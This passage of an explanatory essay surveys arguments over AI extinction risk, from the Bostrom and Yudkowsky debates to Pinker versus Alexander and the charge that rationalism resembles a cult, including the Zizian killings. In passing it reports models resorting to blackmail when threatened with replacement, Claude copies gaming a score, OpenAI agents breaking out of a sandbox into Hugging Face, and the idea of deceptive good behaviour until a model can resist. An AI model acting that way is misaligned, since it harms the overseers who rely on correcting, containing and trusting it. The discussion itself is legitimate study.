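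Cegłowski, who also compared the belief to a religion, made the more serious charge that the subject is "string theory for computer programmers": enjoyable to think about but impossible to test by experiment. He contrasted it with the work of the physicists of 1945, who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They knew the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that it would not, and they went ahead because they had that answer. Nobody can do such a calculation for AI. Cegłowski took that as a reason to distrust the alarm, but it is also a reason to distrust reassurance.

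He had added a qualification, "given our current technology", and the technology has since changed. Researchers can now put a model in a simulated office, threaten to replace it and see whether it resorts to blackmail, as some models have. They can also measure how much AI research an AI can do. Parts of Bostrom's argument that rested on reasoning alone in 2016 can now be tested by experiment, and the results are mixed.

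Engineers have not been able to settle one part of Bostrom's argument, his warning that a machine might behave well until it was strong enough to resist its makers. El Louadi points out that today's chatbots flatter their users and defer to them, which does not look like cold pursuit of power, but on Bostrom's theory a weak machine might do the same. Good behaviour can therefore never count for much against the theory, even though bad behaviour counts for it, and critics can reasonably find this unsatisfactory. The warning could still be true, since a machine hiding its aims would also behave well. The solution is to learn to read what goes on inside the networks, so that the evidence no longer depends on behaviour alone.

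### Bostrom since 2014

Bostrom's own position has changed. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do with their lives if AI went well and solved most practical problems. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is about when to build superintelligence, and considers only the interests of people alive now.

The simplest calculation in the paper compares two lifespans. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and disease, so that everybody kept the death rate of a healthy young adult, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *P* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it then lengthens the average life if

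(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *P* is below about 97%. On those figures, only somebody nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should refuse. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, the condition being old age.

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years, compared with 40 without it, the break-even risk would fall to one in three. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, whose loss is the main reason philosophers, including Bostrom, have treated extinction as so much worse than other disasters. His more elaborate models also account for other considerations, such as the safety research people could do while they waited. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it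 fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

In September 2026 Altman and Musk, who had both praised *Superintelligence* when it came out, backed Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, that delay would lead to more deaths.

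## How engineers answered Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky shares most of Bostrom's premises, but he wants the development of powerful AI to stop. Engineers have been harder on him than on Bostrom, partly for reasons that have little to do with the argument. Bostrom was an Oxford professor whose book hedged nearly every claim, while Yudkowsky never attended high school, published mostly on blogs, and drew a following that looked odd to outsiders. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Singal calls him the "godfather" of the "doomer" camp and a defector from the optimists. The second description is fair, since as a young man Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible.

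He also writes as though the outcome were nearly settled. He begins MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, by admitting that he had tried several times to organise the reasons, given up, and published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead. Zvi Mowshowitz's sympathetic response, *On AGI Ruin*, describes it as the definitive set of rants about why AGI will certainly kill everyone unless something very unexpected happens. An engineer who puts the danger at 10% would agree with Yudkowsky that few problems matter more, but would still have to reject most of his conclusion. Many of his best critics are in that position. They work on AI safety themselves, and some entered the field because of him.

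### One team against the whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing with Robin Hanson, who also wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, about how an intelligence explosion would unfold. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before becoming an economist. Yudkowsky thought a small team might write a program that improved itself far past human level within weeks or even hours, and overtook the rest of the world before anyone could respond. He called this "foom", and the exchange became known as the foom debate.

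He compared it to the first nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to *k* further neutrons. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and one starting neutron produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

In a nuclear chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. One neutron leads to a total of 10, counting itself, when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago took *k* just past 1 by pulling a control rod out a little further. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to improvements in AI. He thought each advance had so far led to only a few others because people did the work, and that a program that did its own research could pass that threshold with little warning.

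Hanson also expected rapid change. He estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years since industry arrived. Those two transitions sped growth up by factors of roughly 280 and 60, so a third one like them would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But he doubted that one project could do this alone. He argued that most improvement comes from many small innovations that firms copy and sell to each other, and that a team that shut itself off would fall behind.

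Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* supports Hanson's side with an example from the writer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and better chips make better computers for designing the next ones. This loop has run for decades and produced continued growth without an explosion. Yudkowsky could reply that Intel's *k* is below 1 because people are still part of the loop, so the example can't show what would happen without them.

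Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the AI that companies went on to build. Hanson wrote admiringly in 2008 of Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense facts into a database since the 1980s. Language models learned far more common sense from raw text, using a fairly simple method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation that a few general ideas would beat large amounts of handmade content. But they needed enormous amounts of money and hardware, several companies have stayed within months of one another, and METR's time horizons have risen along a fairly smooth curve, all of which looks more like Hanson's picture. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, suggested that the two views might be compatible, because steady progress inside a company looks sudden to outsiders who first hear of it on the day the program beats a Go champion.

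In a later round of the same dispute, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expected fast but continuous progress, recorded their odds that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. At 16%, Yudkowsky thought this result twice as likely as Christiano did, so it should double the odds that Yudkowsky has the better model. That is real evidence for him, but only as strong as the evidence one toss landing heads gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.

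### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend that donors support the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). The institute hoped to design a powerful machine with a provably good goal. Karnofsky thought such a machine would be extremely dangerous even if its designers believed they had the goal right, because they might have missed a mistake.

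Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent that carries out its own plans. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. An AGI could handle any question the same way, by calculating the best action and showing it to a person, who then decides.

Yudkowsky replied that a driver can look at a route and see that it is sensible, but nobody could look at a far cleverer machine's plan, such as a list of DNA sequences to order from a laboratory, and tell what the plan would do. He also argued that the tool would have to know what people want in order to choose which plans to show them, so the problem of giving a machine good values would remain. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would also win in the market, because a system that acts for itself is faster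 and learns more than one that waits for permission.

Branwen was right that the market would favor agents over tools. ChatGPT in 2022 was close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense, which showed that his design was possible. But within about two years, companies were giving similar models web browsers, the ability to run code, and permission to act on their own.

By 2016 Karnofsky had withdrawn much of his scepticism, writing that he had changed his mind about the importance of the risk. Open Philanthropy, which he led, made it a major priority. He was less impressed by MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 that year but published its reservations about the research alongside the grant.

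### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks people could learn to control a superintelligence through ordinary science if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he claims there will be no retries.

Christiano answered within weeks, in June 2022. His post began by agreeing that AI systems had a good chance of taking over from humanity, that researchers were not on course to prevent it, and that companies and governments would probably respond badly. He then objected that Yudkowsky conflated the claim that people have to get the final, dangerous system right the first time with the claim that nothing they learn from weaker systems will help them do so. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it, because engineers can watch weaker systems cheat or deceive and study why.

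Christiano also expected AI to help with safety research well before it became dangerous, because checking a proposal is usually easier than thinking of one. Yudkowsky doubted that checking is easier in alignment. If people can't tell a good proposal from a bad one that looks good, training will reward the bad one just as readily. The results from Anthropic's nine copies of Claude partly support both men, since the copies beat the human researchers but also kept trying to game the score.

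In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, far below Yudkowsky's estimate.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is calmer than Christiano. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely, because people will see most of the problems coming and can work on them now. He accepted that some risk remains when AI first becomes able to take over, since its good behaviour before then may not continue. He thought it would be harder to get a company under competitive pressure to use known safety measures. Shah works for one of the AI companies, and he was speaking seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Singal reports that OpenAI did not notice the break-in until Hugging Face told it, which is some evidence against the idea that people will see problems coming. But the break-in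 did little lasting damage, and engineers have since learned from it.

### What training does to a network

The most technical objections concern Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. Natural selection shaped people by a single simple measure, the number of copies of their genes they leave behind, yet people do not pursue that measure, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky calls this "the only case we know about" in a passage quoted in full on TurnTrout, the website of the AI researcher Alex Turner. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI on a simple measure, however exact, will not produce an AI that cares about that measure.

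Turner, in *Some of My Disagreements with List of Lethalities*, replied that we know of billions of other cases. Every human brain has a reward system that reinforces some behaviour, yet every person grows up with values other than the pursuit of reward. Turner therefore agrees that a mind does not simply adopt the measure it learns from, but the human cases turn out fairly regularly. Most people end up loving their children and disliking cruelty, though nobody wrote those goals into them. If researchers understood how that happens, they might get similar results from a network. In Turner's account, a trained mind has many partial values that different situations bring out, rather than one goal that it pushes to the limit.

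Turner owed much of this to Quintin Pope, whom he met at Oregon State University in early 2022. Pope thinks human values are sturdier than they feel from the inside, and that engineers have far more control over a network than evolution had over brains. Engineers can read and change every number in a network, and training directly adjusts the numbers that led to a bad answer. In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

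However, engineers can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do. Training also corrects only the behaviour that the trainers catch. Yudkowsky has always replied to optimists that a network can behave well throughout training and badly in a new situation. Several incidents in 2026 happened when models met a situation their developers had not planned for. But those models were mostly trying to finish a task, and did not reveal a hidden alien goal, as his theory would suggest for a stronger system.

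Some of the evidence for Turner's side comes from his own work on steering vectors, which he helped develop. To make one, a researcher records a network's internal activity on contrasting inputs and subtracts one record from the other. Adding the difference back in while the network runs shifts its behaviour in the chosen direction. In 2024 Anthropic used a related technique to make a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every conversation. These methods give only crude control, but they act on the network's internal workings, which *AGI Ruin* predicted would remain almost entirely opaque to researchers.

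Turner had earlier given the other side one of its few theorems. As a doctoral student, he proved that in a broad class of mathematical settings, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open and gather power, a formal version of instrumental convergence. He later stressed that the theorem is about best strategies, which a trained network need not follow.

In an August 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who calls himself a Yudkowskian, Turner said that in late 2021 he had put the chance of doom at 80% to 85% if people developed AGI. He now put it at 25%, thought that technical alignment had gone "super awesome", and complained that Yudkowsky would not acknowledge his own mistakes. In his essay on *AGI Ruin*, Turner had written that he agreed with most of it, but he struck out that line in January 2024.

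Turner's 25% may seem high for someone who thinks alignment is going so well, but he also thinks that companies are developing AI too quickly, and he would not call what they are doing safe. Two months later he gave a higher figure. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026) reports that he gave the one-in-three estimate at a summit on 23 October and urged companies to slow their largest training runs. He may have been answering slightly different questions each time. If the question was the same, he became more alarmed after a summer of incidents, while his technical disagreement with Yudkowsky did not change.

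Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July over a military contract, not over extinction. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) attributes his resignation to a contract that lets the US military use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner wrote that the limits in Google's contract were even weaker than those in OpenAI's.

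### A ban backed by force

On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky arguing that a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted governments to agree to shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the limit over time. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

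That passage drew more attention than the rest of the article. *Vice* ran a headline attributing to him the view that nuclear war was preferable to advanced AI, and a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky replied in an addendum that he was describing a treaty, that all law ultimately rests on state force, and that he did not support violence by individuals.

Israel enforced arms control this way in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to prevent a nuclear weapon. The case for enforcing an AI ban by force depends on how likely disaster is without one. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 25% and a ban would halve it, the ban would save about a billion lives on average, counting only people now alive. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly through famine.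 On those figures, enforcing the ban is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of such a war by less than about 20 percentage points. If the chance that AI kills everyone is instead Pope and Belrose's 1%, the limit falls to less than one point. An engineer who finds the airstrike passage monstrous may therefore disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about the probability of disaster, or about whether a ban would work.

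The passage came up again in 2026. On 10 April somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs*, Shapira discussed the charge against Yudkowsky with Steven Balik, a data engineer and short seller who had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Balik maintained that the *Time* article was a call for bombing, though he also thought Yudkowsky was mostly full of hot air.

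Yudkowsky asks governments to act under a treaty, so it is unfair to read his article as encouragement to attack a house. But he also tells readers that everyone will die unless somebody stops a few companies, and a reader who believes that may not wait for a treaty. Transformer's article points out how easily the idea of sacrificing one person to save many leads to the conclusion that violence is justified. One attack can't show how often readers draw that conclusion, and almost none have.

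### Which premise the critics reject

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the same argument to general readers in September 2025. Its admirers among engineers included the security expert Bruce Schneier and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Both supplied praise for the publisher to print, but publishers choose such quotes to be favourable, so they are not a representative sample. Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times*, found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. The critics are easier to compare by the step of the argument each rejects.

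Some doubt that superintelligence is coming. Ian Leslie in *The Observer* enjoyed the book but was not convinced that superintelligence was close. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher about to join Harvard's Kennedy School, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he doubts intelligence can rise very far above the human level. That objection has the advantage of being testable as AI progresses.

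Others doubt that a machine could want anything. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and leave the answer to readers and their dictionaries. *Consciousness Still Matters*, a November 2026 essay in The Hinternet, argues that this dodges the issue, because whether AI really has desires affects what it will do. Stockfish is an incomplete example, since it plays to win on the board but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, and the book's argument needs a machine whose aims reach beyond the game. But a machine would fill that gap if it kept pursuing an aim across new situations, which it could do without any inner experience.

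A third group thinks the danger is real but that the authors haven't earned their certainty. Clara Collier, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's earlier writing and complained that it left its premises half explained. The main one is suddenness. If AI improves gradually, people get many chances to correct it, and the claim that they will have only one try needs a separate defence. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety laboratory Redwood Research, liked much of the book but would not follow it to near-certainty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded AI companies, wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, but much less so than the authors suggest. (He has since argued that such warnings backfired.)

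Adam Becker made a more basic complaint in *The Atlantic*, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no scientific case based on evidence. He was largely right that their book relies on analogies and stories. Most of the experiments that might have supplied evidence had not yet been done, and their results so far are mixed.

The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, is harder to place because he has argued that something like AGI may already exist, so he does not doubt the technology. But in September 2026 he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that people believe in because of films, and that he ranks it with an alien landing. Films surely help explain why the public finds the idea easy to picture. They do not explain why I. J. Good or Geoffrey Hinton came to it, and a belief that spread through films can still be true.

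Support for a halt is nearly independent of how much people fear extinction. Casper is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence, but he supports a pause because he fears a handful of companies with enormous power. He would even halt research on aligning a superintelligence with its makers' goals, since success would make those companies stronger. Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute around 2010, told Shapira that the probability of doom by 2050 was in the tens of percents, but he called the people campaigning for a pause "bad people". Steven Levy of *Wired* found Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for preventing the catastrophe less believable than the catastrophe, but admitted that he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

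### Pinker and Alexander

The most prominent exchange of autumn 2026 was between two men who do not build AI: Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog that grew out of the rationalist community. Pinker had been a sceptic for years. In a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced, he called discussions of the threat "unmoored" from biology, psychology and real AI, and described them as chains of abstract reasoning that add one dubious assumption after another. In September, Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and on 26 September he published an open letter with four arguments.

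Pinker's first argument was that the doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as a single scale of power, running from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any real intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answered within days that his case requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will keep getting more intelligent until they surpass people. He recalled that in 2022 Gary Marcus had caught models failing to add one trophy to two trophies, and that Pinker had expected such failures to continue. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), the computer scientist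 Scott Aaronson wrote that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Predictions based on those abilities have since proved more accurate.

Alexander also had evidence for a single scale of intelligence. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one underlying factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in language models' scores on tests from grammar to programming. Human mental abilities correlate in a similar way. IQ tests are based on that finding, which Pinker has defended. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Richard Hanania had suggested to Pinker in 2023 that people who have spent years defending IQ against silly objections may be too ready to extend a single scale to every possible mind.

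Alexander cited a joke paper from 2017 to show what is wrong with Pinker's objection. The paper argued that machines could never be larger than humans because "large" may mean tall, heavy or wide. That argument fails because a cruise ship is larger than a person despite the word's several meanings.

He is right about scale. A common factor is to be expected when the models compared range from tiny to enormous. It is weaker evidence of how two strong models differ, but his argument does not depend on that. His reply is weaker against the other half of Pinker's argument, that a machine that has to learn by experiment can learn only as fast as the experiments run. AI's most spectacular results so far are in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, so they are poor evidence of how quickly it could master biology or engineering. Hanson and Chollet raised the same difficulty, which limits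 how fast a takeover could happen more than whether one could happen.

Pinker also argued in his letter that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. IT之家's Chinese summary, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, reports his example of an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, which he said assumes a system that pursues one goal with mad single-mindedness. Four years earlier, readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* had complained that the theory he was attacking relies on instrumental convergence and does not need a lust for domination. Kaplan's interview with Mounk covers a small example from July that can be explained without such a motive. OpenAI's agents had problems to solve inside a closed environment, and they broke out of it to look for solutions and hints on the internet.

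The complaint about paperclips is stronger. Today's models balance many partly conflicting aims, as Turner's theory would predict, rather than pursuing a single goal. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to expect that more capable models will become more single-minded. The usual one is that companies train models to finish long tasks, and a system that gets distracted will not finish them.

Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He noted that many of the people driving the race come from the circles that warn about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at about 20% and wants more safety research and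 an international agreement to slow down. Both would accept much the same laws for the next few years. They disagree about whether careful engineering, which normally depends on learning from failures, will still work on a system where there may be no second attempt.

The argument has since become more personal. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable and said he would like to read it back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker (2026) used those words as the first heading of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (*Quillette*, 23 November) and directed them at *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone by releasing biological weapons in major cities. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was only six weeks away, and that Alexander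 and his co-authors had called it the single most likely year.

The passage does sound absurd when Pinker quotes it, and any story that detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. But the date is a weaker reason to dismiss it than he implies. In the scenario, AI overtakes its builders in 2027 and the killing comes in mid-2030, and he notes that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later than 2027. An uneventful 2027 would embarrass the forecasters but wouldn't settle the argument. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by refusing to predict the route, which leaves critics nothing to check until the end.

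### His influence on the people who built it

Many of the engineers who rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion had read him first. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and that he might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for it. Altman was surely teasing, since Yudkowsky regarded OpenAI's founding as a disaster.

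The claim about DeepMind is fairly accurate. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Hassabis used the occasion to meet Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He gave money to the institute and invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, partly to have some influence over how they developed the technology.

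"More than anyone else" is an exaggeration, because faster chips and the neural-network research of the 2010s would have arrived without Yudkowsky. But he probably did affect who founded the leading AI companies and how early they started. If so, his warnings sped up the development of the technology he was warning about, at least a little.

Yudkowsky also recruited many of the people now trying to prevent it. Turner told Shapira that in 2016 he searched on a whim for the best Harry Potter fan fiction and found Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. It led him to LessWrong and then to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and in early 2018 he changed the subject of his doctorate to AI safety.

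## The charge that the movement resembles a cult

Alex Turner's route from a Harry Potter novel to LessWrong to a career in AI safety looks to some critics like a religious conversion. In his 2016 talk, Maciej Cegłowski argued that superintelligence lets committed atheists reason their way back to the comforts of religion, because they expect to build an all-powerful being instead of praying to one. Few people outside the technology industry had much reason to care until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and commentators began asking where the people warning of extinction had got the idea.

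### The features critics point to

Eight days after the resignation, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) made the fullest case for the charge in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. He thinks nobody can judge the warnings without knowing the people who give them, and he traces the loudest ones to a single internet subculture about 25 years old. His section headings call Yudkowsky the prophet and the Harry Potter novel his gospel. The rest of the canon is the Sequences, the long series of blog essays on clear thinking that first drew the community together.

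The movement also has an annual ritual, the Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, who now helps run LessWrong, tried it out on nineteen friends in a New York apartment in 2011. They sang about the first winter campfires, put out the last candle and sat together in the dark. In December 2025 nearly 500 people attended the Berkeley version, which had a choir of 28 and chandeliers that dimmed one by one. By then Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%, and at the darkest point he told the audience that he didn't think they were going to make it. Duncan reports that Arnold describes his role as that of a "village priest".

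Members have also lived in shared houses since the community's early days, and they have a conference campus in Berkeley. Much of their money has come from the same few people. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI to funding from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since gone to prison for fraud. It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing in 2024 that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

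Duncan describes these people as members of a social scene, not a secret society. Their friendships, grants and jobs overlap, and the scene's alumni work at the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what "AI safety" means. This is the version of the charge worth taking seriously, because a small circle could talk itself into a mistake and then supply both the people who give the warning and the experts whom journalists call to check it.

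Other versions of the charge are cruder. On the left, Craig Johnson's *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (2026) describes rationalism as a movement built around the end of the world that awaits a "Machine God". Johnson also wrongly states that Yudkowsky runs LessWrong, and he claims that effective altruists would protect the species rather than save poor people's lives, although their largest funders pay for both. On the right, The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls effective altruism "a secular cult" with a priesthood that chooses the causes. Its main complaint is that effective altruists put calculation above family, God and country, which is a moral objection to utilitarians in general and has little to do with cults.

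Politicians had their own reasons to use the label. According to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, the feud between the movement and the Trump administration started when the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Trump then attacked the movement by name in the week after Coxon resigned.

A columnist at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, was more careful. The columnist admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge the danger, called the popular forms of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and said it gave them pause that so many people who fear AI belong to that world. But the columnist also wrote that this doesn't show AI is fine. According to a second post on the site, people from the same circles are everywhere among both those developing AI and those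 sounding the alarm. So if that background discredits the warnings, it also discredits the companies' confidence that superintelligence is close.

### What happened in the smaller groups

Some of the groups that grew out of the community did serious harm. Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to them for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan is a rationalist and knew many of the interviewees personally, which probably made their answers franker and perhaps made the article gentler. Brennan counts about half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some of the groups seem to have hurt nobody.

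Leverage Research, an independent organisation, set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Its staff drew diagrams of one another's goals and beliefs and questioned each other, sometimes for hours. They came to think that mental states, which they called "demons", could pass from person to person through tiny facial expressions. The term was a metaphor at first, but many later took the occult literally. In some teams, deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame.

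Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, had different problems. One man had the final say on its beliefs, and members accuse him of serious abuse. One member told Brennan that the camp was wonderful when that man was away.

Brennan found that groups did better when they had work in the outside world. The Leverage team that developed a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that spent ten hours at a time working on one another's minds did not. People at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, learned to drive and got programming jobs. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clear thinking, mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't help. Brennan judges the Center comparatively kindly, but Duncan reports that some former participants in rationalist workshops describe them as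 coercive.

Brennan partly blames the Sequences for drawing people devoted to clear thinking into these groups, because they seem to promise that a learnable art of thinking will solve a reader's problems and admit them to the small elite that shapes humanity's future. That promise appeals most to people in trouble, who also find it hardest to leave. Many also distrust ordinary experts, and some end up looking for somebody even more right to follow. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

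The community also admires people who act on the full implications of their beliefs, even when the action is odd or breaks rules. This did some good early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when rationalists worried sooner than most, but it is dangerous when the belief is wrong. Fear of AI adds to the pressure to act, because almost any sacrifice seems small compared with human extinction. According to Brennan, people who expect the end of humanity but lack the skills to work on AI may attach themselves to any project that claims to help, and the unlucky ones join a group that mistreats them.

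Brennan's interviews are good evidence of how such groups go wrong but not of how often they arise, because Brennan set out to interview people from troubled groups. The San Francisco Bay Area also has a long tradition of inward-looking communities unconnected to Yudkowsky. Without a count of comparable groups among, say, yoga teachers or start-up founders, nobody can tell whether rationalists form more of them than their neighbours do.

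The community's most famous scare was over an idea rather than a group. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the monster that kills whoever looks at it, because only people who had heard the argument would be in danger. Yudkowsky angrily deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years, which made it far more famous. He has said that he never accepted the argument but objected to anyone spreading an idea they thought might harm its readers. Some readers reportedly lost sleep over it, but most treated it as a puzzle.

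### The Zizians

The Zizians took such puzzles literally. Outsiders named the group after Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz, and according to New Humanist it has never had more than about a dozen members. LaSota held that eating meat is close to murder and that a superintelligent AI would agree and punish the people who did it. Members at first attended ordinary rationalist gatherings, then lived on boats and in box trucks, largely cut off from former friends.

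Most reports link six deaths to the group, though New Humanist counts at least seven. In 2022 several members allegedly attacked their California landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword, and he shot one of them dead. Later that year the parents of a member, Michelle Zajko, were killed at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 Lind was killed shortly before he was due to testify. Three days later a border agent, David Maland, and a group member, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont.

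Brennan believes the violence followed from a version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Yudkowsky had proposed that people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons like them. It can seem to follow that nobody should ever give in to a threat, because people known to be unyielding will receive fewer threats. According to Brennan, the Zizians concluded that one should always escalate. The argument only works if the other side can predict the response and will back down because of it, which is unrealistic to expect of a landlord or a border patrol. Brennan admits to some speculation, since the group has no former members to interview. But the man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog, which suggests that the ideas influenced him without a leader applying pressure in person.

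The Independent reported in *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* that, in February 2026, seven members were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. The California cases included two members awaiting trial over the 2022 attack and a third charged with Lind's murder, according to the newspaper's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*.

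In June prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents. The district attorney said "We don't have a smoking gun" but that many smaller pieces of evidence pointed to her, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. She has said she is innocent. In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the traffic stop, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026). They say the agents already knew that Bauckholt's visa was valid and decided to detain the pair on suspicion of smuggling people. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that the hearing on 28 September was the first in Youngblut's case for more than a year.

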